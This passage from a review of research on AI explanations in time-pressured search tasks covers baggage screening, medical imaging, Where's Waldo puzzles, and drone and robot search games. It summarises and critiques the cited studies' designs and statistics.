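### Confirming a target and proving absence

If an AI reports a gun and highlights it, the person can check just the highlighted spot. In the example with 20 items, that takes a quarter of a second instead of up to 5 seconds. In Fok and Weld's terms, the highlight works like a certificate, since it makes the result of a hard search quick to check. The highlight can also expose a false alarm, such as a hairdryer reported as a gun.

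To confirm that a bag contains no gun, a person has to search the whole image rather than check a single spot. A heatmap of the regions that influenced the AI doesn't remove the need for this search, because it can show where the AI found evidence but not whether the AI would have recognized a gun in the regions it doesn't highlight. The AI may have missed a gun because the region containing it had no influence on the output.

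A highlight can therefore make it quick to check the AI's answer when it reports a target, but checking a report that nothing is there takes as long as before. Under the cost-of-reading model, people in a hurry should be most tempted to accept the AI's advice without checking when it has found nothing. In security or medicine, a missed target is usually the most harmful error.

### Finding Waldo

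In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) gave 239 people online "Where's Waldo?" puzzles, crowded drawings that may or may not include a man called Waldo. An AI suggested whether Waldo was visible. Greinecker varied the explanation and the difficulty of the pictures, and set a time limit for half of the decisions.

People saw one of four versions of the advice, with about 60 people in each group:

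- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion with the AI's confidence value
- the suggestion with highlighted regions
- the suggestion with both

The highlights imitated the output of LIME, a method that shows which parts of an image most influenced a model's answer. They were mock-ups, so the study tested how people respond to such highlights rather than how faithfully LIME describes a model.

The time limit made people less accurate and less confident, but it also made them trust the AI's suggestions more and follow them more often. In the luggage experiment, by contrast, time pressure did not make people depend more on the aid.

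Highlights sped up people's responses and raised trust and compliance, but did not increase the number of correct answers. Compliance rose mainly when Waldo was in the picture, both when the AI correctly reported him and when it wrongly suggested that he wasn't there.

The two situations help explain why accuracy did not improve. A highlight let people confirm at a glance that the AI had found Waldo, so they accepted right advice more often. They also accepted the AI's advice more often when it had missed him, although a highlight could not help them check, and each extra acceptance was an error. The gains and losses may have roughly cancelled out. The rise in compliance did not come mainly from cases where the AI reported a Waldo who wasn't there, perhaps because people could see that the highlighted figure was someone else.

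The same highlight seems to have helped people check positive advice but persuaded them to accept negative advice. Greinecker compares this to medicine, where a doctor might accept an AI's wrong conclusion that a patient has no tumour. Most of the time participants saved may also have little value in medicine if it came from ending a search early.

### Saliency maps and similar examples in baggage screening

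Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, compared two kinds of explanation in an online baggage-screening task. They analysed data from 280 US adults, who looked for guns, knives and tools such as pliers in X-ray images. One group saw a saliency map highlighting the area the AI had used to identify the object. A second group saw two similar objects of the type the AI had reported, taken from its training data. A third group saw no explanation.

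Each person screened 39 bags. The AI was right about the first 12, wrong about the next 3 and right about the last 24. The three errors were all false alarms for some people and all misses for others. The researchers chose easy bags for these trials so that people could notice the errors without feedback. In a pilot study, people without AI help screened bags with 91.3% accuracy.

For each bag, people said whether they agreed with the AI. They could then accept its result, give their own answer or open the bag. Opening the bag revealed the correct answer but delayed the next bag by 10 seconds. People earned 15 cents for each correct answer.

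Wang and colleagues describe the task as time-sensitive, but they set no deadline for each bag. Participants had 30 minutes for all the bags, or about 46 seconds each, and saw a countdown on the screen. The whole study, including the tutorial and questionnaires, took about 29 minutes on average, so most participants could not have come close to the limit. But they did not know how many bags were left, so they may have hurried in case there were many.

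Always seeing similar examples made people agree with the AI more often than always seeing saliency maps or never seeing an explanation. The latter two conditions led to about the same level of agreement. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, which is unsurprising because the AI was right about 36 of the 39 bags and most people could do the task alone.

The difference appeared when the AI was wrong. People who saw similar examples were more likely to go along with the errors than people who saw saliency maps, and they made fewer correct decisions. Their odds of a correct decision were about a quarter as high (odds ratio 0.255, 95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.578). For example, if people with saliency maps had been right 90% of the time, people with similar examples would have been right about 70% of the time.

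A saliency map can show that the AI has mistaken a harmless object for a weapon, because it marks the object. Two pictures of real guns show what guns look like but not where in the bag to look. Both also come from the category the AI has already chosen, which biases the comparison towards the AI's answer. Wang and colleagues note that studies with better results for similar examples had also shown examples from other categories. Someone who sees two guns and two hairdryers next to the suspicious object can judge which it resembles more.

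When the AI found nothing, the researchers explained the result in text instead of pictures. The saliency group read that the AI "did not find any attributes that can be recognized as an illicit object", and the other group read that it had found nothing similar to the illicit objects it had learned from. The researchers expected pictures to be unhelpful here, because a saliency map would highlight an empty area and similar examples would show other harmless bags.

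When the AI missed a weapon, the two groups therefore read nearly the same sentence. The large difference between the groups when the AI was wrong combines misses and false alarms, so it probably comes mostly from the false alarms, where the pictures differed. It may also reflect habits people formed over the first 12 bags.

People who could ask for an explanation did so much more often when the AI raised a false alarm than when it missed a weapon. People facing false alarms also opened the bag more often (odds ratio 3.4). After the errors, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more often than people who had seen false alarms. They also rated it as having more integrity and being less harmful, although missing a weapon is the more dangerous error.

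Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures made false alarms more obvious and so more damaging to the AI's reputation. That is plausible, but in a false alarm the AI also names an object for people to check, which it doesn't do in a miss. The experiment can't separate these causes because the kind of error and the kind of explanation changed together.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Doctors who read scans also search for targets, and marking the target's location has helped them in some studies. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding in the brain. Each person read the same 50 CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The researchers set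 no deadline, but they measured how long people took to read the scans.

Annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice, and improved their performance and confidence. They helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This fits the difference between confirming a target and proving its absence. An annotation can mark a faint bleed that the reader would have missed, but there is nothing to mark in a healthy brain.

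*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports a trial in which the AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with reading without AI. If doctors were right 80% of the time without AI, that would raise their accuracy to about 88%. The factor of 1.84 includes the benefit of the advice itself, so it overstates what the annotations added. It also leaves out the scans for which the advice was wrong.

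Correct annotated advice saved an average of 1.8 seconds a scan, which was not statistically significant. Yesil attributes the small saving to the effort of verifying the marked features. Even if an annotation makes a bleed quick to confirm, a careful doctor still has to spend much of the time reading the rest of the scan to rule out other problems.

Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice. This is more likely when most of the AI's advice is correct. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 15% of the correct advice makes 6 errors, while a doctor who accepts half of the wrong advice makes 5. *Calibrating Reliance* reports the same problem in other medical tasks, such as reading knee MRIs and spinal X-rays. In its simulations, more than 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before seeing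 the AI's. The AI's advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, mainly because they rejected good advice. People may find it hard to give up an answer they have already committed to.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared local and global explanations of AI advice on chest X-rays. A local explanation highlighted the part of the X-ray that had led to the advice. A global explanation used typical examples to show what the AI looks for. The 220 physicians were more accurate with local explanations when the advice was right, and they spent less time considering it. But they also followed the advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong, so they probably saved some of that time by checking less. As with the brain scans, the researchers measured the physicians' speed but did not test a deadline.

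In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed medical experts example-based explanations of an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The experts could predict the AI's decisions, and were more likely to certify the AI as correct when it was right than when it was wrong. This is encouraging, but the explanations may not have caused the difference, because experts can often tell from the X-ray itself whether a diagnosis is right.

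Less experienced readers seem to have more to gain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* covers a study suggesting that physicians in internal and emergency medicine may especially benefit from annotated AI advice on X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that explanations also helped less experienced readers more in breast imaging. These readers have more errors to correct, but they may also be less able to recognize when a highlight is in the wrong place.

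Explanations can mislead specialists too. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts saw a model's predictions explained with typical examples and scores for visual characteristics. They trusted the model more when a wrong prediction came with an explanation than when it did not. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is worrying because users most need an explanation to raise doubts when the prediction is wrong.

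The form of a written explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists diagnosed most accurately when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. Radiologists were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to compare with the image than a list of plausible diagnoses does.

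Highlights may be less useful when the abnormality is easy to find. In research on skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. A photograph of a skin condition usually shows the affected area plainly, so highlighting it does little to help the clinician identify the condition.

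## Searching terrain with drone teammates

Someone searching terrain often has to judge an AI's advice from the display alone, because the suggested location may be several minutes' walk away. The display can show the searcher where to go, how likely a target is at each place, or both. Experimenters have compared these options in games where a person works with drones or a robot.

### From sensor readings to a route

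The system divides the terrain into square cells and estimates the probability that each one contains a target. The estimate before any readings is called the prior. Every cell starts with the same prior if nobody knows where the targets are, but rescue teams usually have some information. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) uses cells 30 metres across and averages several models of where missing people end up. One model lowers the probability with distance from the person's last known location, and another raises it along feasible directions towards their destination.

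Language models can also help set priorities. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) simulates a wilderness search in which a language model reads written clues and ranks the 50 most promising of 784 cells for ten drones. All other cells get zero priority, so a misread clue could keep the drones away from the victim for a whole search cycle.

As drones fly over the squares, their sensors report a target or no target, sometimes wrongly. The system then updates each square's probability with Bayes' rule. For a positive reading, the rule is

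new probability = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

In the mine search described below, the drone's simulated sensor missed 1% of mines and gave a false positive on 10% of empty squares. Suppose a square has a prior of 10%. After one positive reading, its probability is

(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.099 ÷ 0.189 = 0.52

After one positive reading from a sensor that detects 99% of mines, the probability that the square contains a mine is only slightly above 50%, because empty squares are so much more common than mines that they produce nearly as many false positives as there are real detections. Further readings change the probability quickly.

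| Readings of the square | Probability of a mine |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One positive | 52% |
| Two positives | 92% |
| One positive, then one negative | 1.2% |
| One negative | 0.1% |

A negative reading is stronger evidence than a positive one. Empty squares produce negative readings 90 times as often as mines do, while mines produce positive readings only about 10 times as often as empty squares, so it takes roughly two positives to cancel one negative. These figures assume that errors on repeated readings are independent. If a buried tin can caused a false positive every time, a second positive would add no new evidence of a mine.

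A planner then turns the map into a route. The mine search used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the reward for each action. The person's planner rewarded moving to squares likely to hold a mine and defusing mines, and penalized leaving a mine behind. A separate planner sent the drone to squares with a near 50% chance of holding a mine, where another reading would be most informative. It also steered the drone away from the person so that the two covered more ground.

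The system repeats this cycle every turn, so the route can change abruptly. Suppose a player stands midway between two squares that have each had one positive reading. The planner picks the eastern square, and the player takes a step towards it. The drone then flies over that square again and gets a negative reading, so the square's probability drops from 52% to 1.2% and the route now leads west. The advice has improved, but a player who sees only an arrow can't tell why it reversed.

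### Arrows and heatmaps in a search for mines

Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes built this system for a 2022 experiment modelled on the computer game Minesweeper. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) describes it in full. Nineteen people wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlaid the system's guidance on a real room, and walked around a 9-by-5 grid with four hidden mines. Each turn, they moved one square or tried to defuse a mine where they stood. Moving off a mine without defusing it set it off, which lowered their score but did not end the round. A simulated drone flew over three squares per turn.

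Everyone played one round with each of three displays. The first showed arrows on the floor leading to the next square where the system recommended defusing. The second showed a heatmap of the probabilities, from purple for low to yellow for high, and the third showed both. Luebbers calls the arrows prescriptive guidance because they recommend an action, and the heatmap descriptive guidance because it gives information and leaves the decision to the person.

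| | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (average rank, 3 = most trusted) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| Time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Compliance with the arrows | 83% | – | 78% |
| Compliance, leaving out decisions to defuse | 90% | – | 83% |

People trusted the heatmap, whether alone or combined with arrows, more than the arrows alone. They finished about a fifth faster with the combined display than with the heatmap alone. Eleven of the 19 said they would choose the combined display for a fourth round.

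The participants' comments suggest why the heatmap raised trust. Participants disliked sudden reversals, which Luebbers calls switchbacks, and couldn't tell what had caused them when they saw only arrows. With the heatmap, a player who saw a yellow square turn purple had a reason to turn round, and one participant said they could "see how confident the system was in its choices".

The heatmap also gives people a reason to ignore an arrow. If the arrow leads past a square with a 50% chance of a mine, a cautious player may stop to defuse it anyway. The heatmap could therefore raise trust while lowering compliance.

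It is less certain that compliance fell. The drop from 83% to 78% could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.20), and the drop from 90% to 83% narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Both tests were one-tailed, so they checked only for a fall in compliance. Testing for a change in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-values. The degrees of freedom also suggest that the tests treated the two rounds as if different people had played them, which loses the advantage of having each person try every display. A later summary, Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes's *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, nevertheless describes greater independence as a validated result.

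The order of the rounds is another problem. The researchers varied whether arrows or the heatmap came first, but the combined display always came last because people had to learn its two parts separately. By then they had played two rounds, which could have made them faster, more confident and more willing to rely on their own judgment, regardless of what the display showed.

Ignoring the arrows may add fewer moves when people can see a reason to ignore them. People who followed the arrows more finished in fewer moves when they saw only arrows (r = −0.49), but compliance and moves were almost unrelated when they also saw the heatmap (r = −0.11). This could be because the heatmap helped people choose which arrows to ignore, but with so few people, the two correlations could easily differ this much by chance.

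### Four ways to justify a new route

In 2023, Luebbers and colleagues used a treasure hunt to address the complaint about unexplained route changes. Players on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk had 60 turns to search an 18-by-27-square maze for 25 buried treasures. On each turn, they either moved to an adjacent square or dug where they stood. They played two rounds and earned $3 plus 5 cents for each treasure.

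When the drones' recommended route changed enough to surprise a player, a justification appeared. The researchers designed four kinds, and each player saw only one of them. Two were policy-based, giving the expected results of the new route and the old one in a sentence:

- The global version compared how many treasures each route would find overall.
- The local version compared how many moves each route would take to find the next treasure.

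The other two were map-based (the researchers call them environment-based) and showed probabilities. The display alternated every 1.5 seconds between the values before and after the change:

- The global version showed a heatmap of the whole maze, with percentages at the old and new destinations.
- The local version showed the colours and percentages for those two destinations only.

A control group saw the recommended route but no justifications. The researchers recruited 104 people and excluded 13 who found no treasure or repeatedly stopped playing for long periods. That left 91 players in five groups of 17 to 19.

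| | Global policy | Local policy | Global map | Local map | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 84.7% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Compliance when a justification was due | 56.5% | 54.5% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.30 | 1.40 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| Seconds per move when a justification was due | 1.74 | 1.66 | 2.49 | 3.39 | 1.85 |
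| Trust (out of 7) | 4.15 | 3.94 | 5.23 | 4.80 | 4.87 |

A justification was "due" whenever the timing rule called for one. The researchers ran the same rule for the control group without showing any justifications, so they could compare similar moments.

When the two policy-based groups are pooled and the two map-based groups are pooled, players with policy-based justifications complied on 83% of moves, compared with 73% for those with map-based justifications and 71% for the control group, which had none. They found 8.9 treasures, compared with 7.4 and 6.3. The policy-based groups scored significantly higher than both others on both measures, while the map-based groups did not differ significantly from the control.

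Trust followed a different order, averaging 5.03 with map-based justifications, 4.87 with none and 4.05 with policy-based ones. Only the difference between map-based and policy-based justifications was significant, so the experiment does not show that either type raised or lowered trust compared with giving none. Players also rated the map-based justifications easier to interpret and more useful (5.20 against 4.28), although they did worse with them.

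A sentence comparing the results of two routes gives a player little to think about, whereas a map lets them make their own plan. For example, a player two steps from a square with a 40% chance may prefer it to a distant square with a 60% chance, even if the planner has found several good squares on the way to the distant one. Weighing such options takes time, and these players were usually no better at it than the planner.

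### Whether the messages changed the moves

The groups with the lowest average trust in the drones followed them most and found the most treasure, the opposite of what a simple account of explanation would lead us to expect. A justification can therefore accompany better choices without raising trust. These are group averages, though, and within each group the more trusting players may still have followed the drones more.

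It is also unclear whether the policy-based messages worked by persuading players to accept the new route. When a justification was due, players with policy-based messages complied 55.5% of the time and control players 48.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the 13-point overall gap in compliance between the two groups must have come from the other turns. The timing rule called for 5 justifications in a 21-turn demonstration game. If the rate was similar in the experiment, turns with justifications contributed only about 2 of the 13 points. Even if half of all turns had come with a justification, they would have contributed fewer than 4 points.

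The messages may have had a delayed effect. A player who reads several times that the new route is better may stop questioning the green line, even on turns with no message. This would also explain why players with policy-based messages made ordinary moves faster than the control group. The National Academies committee similarly expected explanations to help later decisions more than the current one.

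*When Robots Say No* found a delayed effect on trust in another search game, in which 38 people searched a burning building with a robot and needed its help to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help and returned 30 seconds later. In both versions the robot had to help someone evacuate first, but half of the players saw only "I'm busy", while the others read the reason.

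When the robot refused, players' trust in it fell sharply on a 10-point scale, from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end, trust had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. The explanation made little difference at the moment of refusal but seems to have changed how players judged the robot afterwards. The robot refused only once, and for a good reason, and the players had to use it for some fires whatever they thought of it.

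The treasure hunt results could also be due to chance, because each group had fewer than 20 players and some groups may have contained more people inclined to follow a line. The researchers did not record how players behaved before they saw any justifications, which would have helped rule this out. The control group also never saw the old route in grey, so comparisons with that group measure the combined effect of the grey line and the message.

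Compliance and success were strongly correlated (0.77 across all players), as expected with competent drones. The researchers acknowledge that if the recommendations had been poor, the policy-based groups would probably have done much worse because of overreliance. They recommend policy-based justifications for competent robots and quick decisions, and map-based ones when the robot is weaker or the person more expert. Their results fit the first recommendation, but they did not test the second because the drones' ability did not vary.

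The game limited turns rather than time, so it also did not test quick decisions under a deadline. A time limit might increase the advantage of policy-based messages, because players who received them moved faster. At the average speeds, these players took about 81 seconds to make 60 moves. In the same time, control players would have made about 43 moves and players with map-based justifications about 39. But players facing a real clock would probably speed up, and they might stop reading the messages.

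### A robot with a faulty camera

An earlier experiment did vary the robot's ability. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched eight buildings in a simulated town on each of three missions. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart its search of the town.

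One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. The robot gave either no explanation or one of three kinds: what its chemical sensor and camera had found, those findings plus what its microphone had picked up, or its confidence as a percentage. The results below are for the faulty robot.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
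|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |

Reports from two sensors did not help. Even if players learned that the camera was unreliable, they couldn't tell whether gunmen were present when it showed none. The microphone helped them find out, because a suspicious conversation in an apparently empty building was a reason to put on the gear. The percentage provided the same warning more briefly, since the robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed.

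These explanations seem to have helped people check the advice as well as making them follow it more. Each decision was between gear and no gear, so a correct decision meant following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Compared with no explanation, confidence percentages raised correct decisions by 20.0 percentage points and compliance by 10.4. Assuming the robot gave both groups the same share of wrong advice, the share of all decisions in which players followed right advice rose by 15.2 points, and the share in which they followed wrong advice fell by 4.8. The same calculation for three sensors gives 11.2 and 3.9 points. These estimates are approximate because players who died had to repeat buildings and may have received a different mix of advice.

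Much of the gain therefore came from accepting good advice. Someone killed in a building that the robot called safe has reason to wear the gear everywhere. With a percentage, they can tell when it is safe to save time by leaving it off.

With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust, decisions or mission success. Players found out whether each assessment was right as soon as they entered the building, so they could learn to rely on the robot without reading its reasons. Treasure hunters got less conclusive feedback, because an empty square could mean bad advice or bad luck, and they could not see what they would have found on the route they rejected. This may be why justifications could still help them when the drones were competent.

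These effects may be smaller than they appear. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence versions in a second round, after seeing that two sensors had achieved little. They also excluded 18 of 220 participants for incomplete data, all of them from groups with explanations. If the people who gave up were the least attentive, excluding them would make the explanation groups look better than they should. Players who saw only a percentage also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although the percentage contained no information about the camera.

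### Descriptions and prescriptions on a clock

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) compared descriptive and prescriptive displays in a study of 180 people, in six groups of 30. Participants defended cities from missiles rather than searching terrain, but they did so under time pressure. Each level lasted two minutes, with three new missiles every four or five seconds, and only some of the missiles threatened a city.

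Players worked with and without an automated aiming agent that made the wrong decision 20% of the time. Each group saw a different display. The table shows how each display, without the agent, changed players' scores compared with no help. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles that players hit with the share of their hits that were threats.

| Display | Type | Change in score |
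|---|---|---|
| Numbers giving each missile's priority | Descriptive | +0.05 |
| Predicted paths of the missiles | Descriptive | +0.04 |
| Graph of recent performance | Descriptive | +0.01 |
| Squares sized by the target's importance | Prescriptive | +0.04 |
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | Prescriptive | −0.04 |
| Lines showing the agent's plan | Prescriptive | −0.08 |

The descriptive displays did better on average, but the three prescriptive displays differed more from one another than the two types did. Two of the labels are also debatable. The number showing which missile to shoot first was labeled descriptive, though it is arguably a recommendation, and the shape marking whether a missile is a threat arguably describes the missile but was labeled prescriptive. If those two labels were swapped, the average change would be the same for both types.

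The paper's conclusions conflict. Its discussion first says that prescriptive displays gave better overall support, and later that people performed better with descriptive ones. The paper also concludes that trust changed independently of reliance, but its results and discussion sections contradict each other on how trust differed between displays. According to the results section, players who saw the agent's plan trusted the aiming agent more than players who saw the threat shapes and took control from it less, so trust and reliance moved together. The discussion reverses the trust comparison, which would mean that trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. The statistics given with the comparison support the results section.

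A maze experiment gives clearer evidence that directions suit people in a hurry. In *Actionable Guidance Outperforms Map and Compass Cues in Demanding Immersive VR Wayfinding* (Varshney, Turkstra and colleagues, 2026), 42 people had 20 seconds to walk to a painting in a foggy virtual maze. In every trial, a wall came down in front of them, forcing them to find another way. They had an arrow pointing towards the painting, a small map showing the maze and the painting, or a compass bar.

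People were about 7% faster with the arrow than with the map and 10% faster than with the compass. They also spent less time looking at the arrow, and they noticed more of the objects they passed than they did with the map. That could matter to a rescuer, who has to watch for hazards while following directions. Most people who used the arrow said they had simply followed it, while people with the compass more often relied on their memory of the maze.

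The arrow in this maze always gave the painting's correct location. But a search system's arrow points to where a target may be, and someone who merely follows it has little chance of noticing a bad estimate. The experiment also had no version without a time limit, so it can't show whether the arrow's advantage grows as time gets shorter.

### Larger searches

The mine search had only 45 squares, so the planner could recalculate the route every turn. On a mountainside, the same method would be too slow to give live advice. Luebbers therefore groups the squares into regions and has the planner work on two levels. In an avalanche, drones could use transponder signals to guide rescuers to a promising region, where they would probe the snow themselves. People would see only the probabilities relevant to their next decision rather than a map of thousands of squares.

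In a larger search, the human teammate may also be an operator who never enters the terrain. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, had people supervise six simulated drones searching a town for about 20 missing people in 20 minutes. Each part of the town had a probability of containing a missing person, and the operator could change it after receiving new intelligence. The drones used a neural network to spot people in their camera images. Because such networks can mistake rocks and tree limbs for people, the operator had to approve each sighting, which meant searching the images as well.

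An advising agent predicted the long-term effects of possible actions and recommended up to three, such as checking a sighting, dealing with a stuck drone or changing how cautiously the drones reported targets. Barr and colleagues report that teams performed significantly better with this advice than without it. They did not test whether explaining the advice would help further. In a preliminary version, the agent's messages had their own tab, and operators often missed important ones because they felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts. The researchers then put the messages and alerts in a single list, in different colours.

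## How much to explain, and when

The designer of an AI teammate that explains itself has to choose how much it explains, when, and whether the system or the person initiates the explanation. These choices are separate. For example, a drone system could send one line of text on every turn or a full map only when the route changes, and it could send either automatically or on request.

### When a change of plan needs a reason

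In the treasure hunt, Luebbers and colleagues treated every justification as an interruption whose benefit had to outweigh the disruption. Their timing rule adapts value-of-information theory, a way of working out whether a piece of information is worth getting. Robots normally use such calculations to decide whether to interrupt a person with a question, but this system used them to decide whether to interrupt the player with an explanation.

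The rule compares the new recommendation with what the player expects, which it takes to be the last recommendation. It measures two gaps. The gap in expected reward is

D = |reward expected from the new route − reward the player expects from the old route|

The gap between the routes is

T = the sum of g^d over every square that is on one route but not the other

Here d is the straight-line distance from the player to the square, and g is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, a square next to the player adds 0.5 to T, while one that is five squares away adds only 0.03. Luebbers and colleagues gave nearby squares more weight because earlier research suggested that people care more about actions close to them.

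The value of a justification is then

V = the largest of a × D, b × T, and c × D + e × T

The system shows the justification only if V is greater than C, the penalty for interrupting. Designers tune C and the weights a, b, c and e for each task. Because V is the largest of the three terms, one big gap of either kind or two moderate gaps together can trigger a justification.

Suppose that g is 0.5, C is 0.8, and V is the largest of D, 0.5T and 0.6D + 0.4T. The old route runs east for three squares, and the new one runs north for three squares from the start. The six squares that differ are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 on each route, so T is 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or 1.75. If the routes share their first three squares and then separate in the same way, T is 0.36. The table shows what the rule does in four cases, with D measured in treasures.

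| Change of route | D | T | V | Justification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at once, same reward | 0 | 1.75 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Turns at once, slightly different reward | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Turns later, slightly different reward | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | No |
| Turns later, very different reward | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | Yes |

The rule calls for silence only in the third case, where the player can keep walking for three squares and has little to gain or lose. The readings may also change again before the player reaches the turn.

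V measures how surprising a recommendation is, which can differ from how useful an explanation would be. Information is normally valuable because it could change a decision, so a player who would have followed the new line anyway gains nothing from a justification, however surprising the line is. The rule also doesn't account for whether the new readings are reliable, and it can miss delayed benefits, such as the recovery of trust after the robot's refusal in *When Robots Say No*.

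The cost C corresponds to the value of reading time in the cost-of-reading model, so it should rise as a deadline approaches. Luebbers and colleagues tuned C for the game as a whole, but a system for emergencies could raise it when the person is short of time, and so justify only the most surprising changes.

Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction, whom Luebbers and colleagues call experts, watched recordings of three 21-turn games. Each time a recording paused, the students rated how useful a justification would be at that point, from 1 to 5.

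| Timing | Justifications | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the rule called for one | 5 | 4.16 |

The comparison with fixed intervals is more informative because both games had five justifications. The low rating for explaining on every turn is partly due to averaging over 21 justifications. If five of them were as useful as the five that the rule picked, the other 16 would have averaged about 1.8. That suggests most of them added little, but not that they did any harm.

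The students only watched the game, so unnecessary messages did them no harm, and their ratings can't show whether good timing improves decisions. The treasure hunt can't show this either, because the same rule was used for every group that received justifications.

### Volunteering reasons or waiting for questions

Explaining only on request would spare people most unwanted messages, but asking takes effort. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, point out that someone who needs information has to work out what to ask, phrase the question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in. If the information arrives without a request, they only have to notice it and take it in.

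One study compared the two approaches in a search-and-rescue task built in the video game Minecraft. Sixty people each worked with a robot exploring a partly collapsed building. Participants watched the robot's video feed and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. The robot appeared autonomous, but a trained researcher controlled it and sent its text messages, mostly from a script.

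Each person did two 20-minute missions. In each one, the robot met four blocked routes and four unexpected openings that gave it reasons to leave the agreed plan. The second mission also had a collapsing wall and critically injured victims who died if the team did not reach them within ten minutes. The researchers divided people into four groups of 15:

- In the "always explain" group, the robot volunteered its reasons for leaving the plan and answered further questions.
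- In the "explain if asked" group, it gave reasons only on request.
- In the "pull prime" group, it also gave reasons only on request, but people had started their training by asking it a question.
- In the "never explain" group, it replied to requests for reasons by saying that it was unable to help.

Chiou and colleagues added the pull-prime group after pilot tests in which most people who could ask for explanations didn't. A system that explains only when asked may therefore explain very little. The training led people to ask more questions, but the extra questions were mostly about where the robot was and what it had found, not why it had done something. People keeping a map up to date may have found the robot's position more useful than explanations of its actions.

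The four strategies did not differ significantly in the number of victims people recorded correctly (p = 0.73), map accuracy (p = 0.14), perceived workload, or trust in the robot. The always-explain group made more accurate maps than the pull-prime group (p = 0.020), but the researchers ran six pairwise comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that teams did best with a moderate level of explanation and a robot that volunteered information. They base this mainly on regressions that relate the results of all 120 missions to the number of messages of each kind. Performance rose with the number of explanations up to a point and then fell. If the published coefficients apply to the raw counts, about one explanation per mission was best, both for recording victims (0.46 ÷ (2 × 0.23) = 1.0) and for map accuracy (8.65 ÷ (2 × 3.80) = 1.1).

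That figure is low for a "moderate level", and it covers only answers to "why" questions. When the robot volunteered a reason, the researchers counted it as ordinary information. The two regressions gave different results for that kind of message. Map accuracy was highest when the robot volunteered a moderate amount, but the curve for recording victims dips in the middle. The regressions also treat each person's two missions as if different people had done them, and they can't show whether the messages caused the results.

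The experiment may have missed a benefit of volunteered explanations. People could often see from the video why the robot had turned round, so they needed its explanations less. The always-explain group also had the least experience with Minecraft, rating their experience 3.27 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.73 in the explain-if-asked group. The case for volunteering reasons therefore still depends more on the effort it saves than on measured results.

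### How much detail to show

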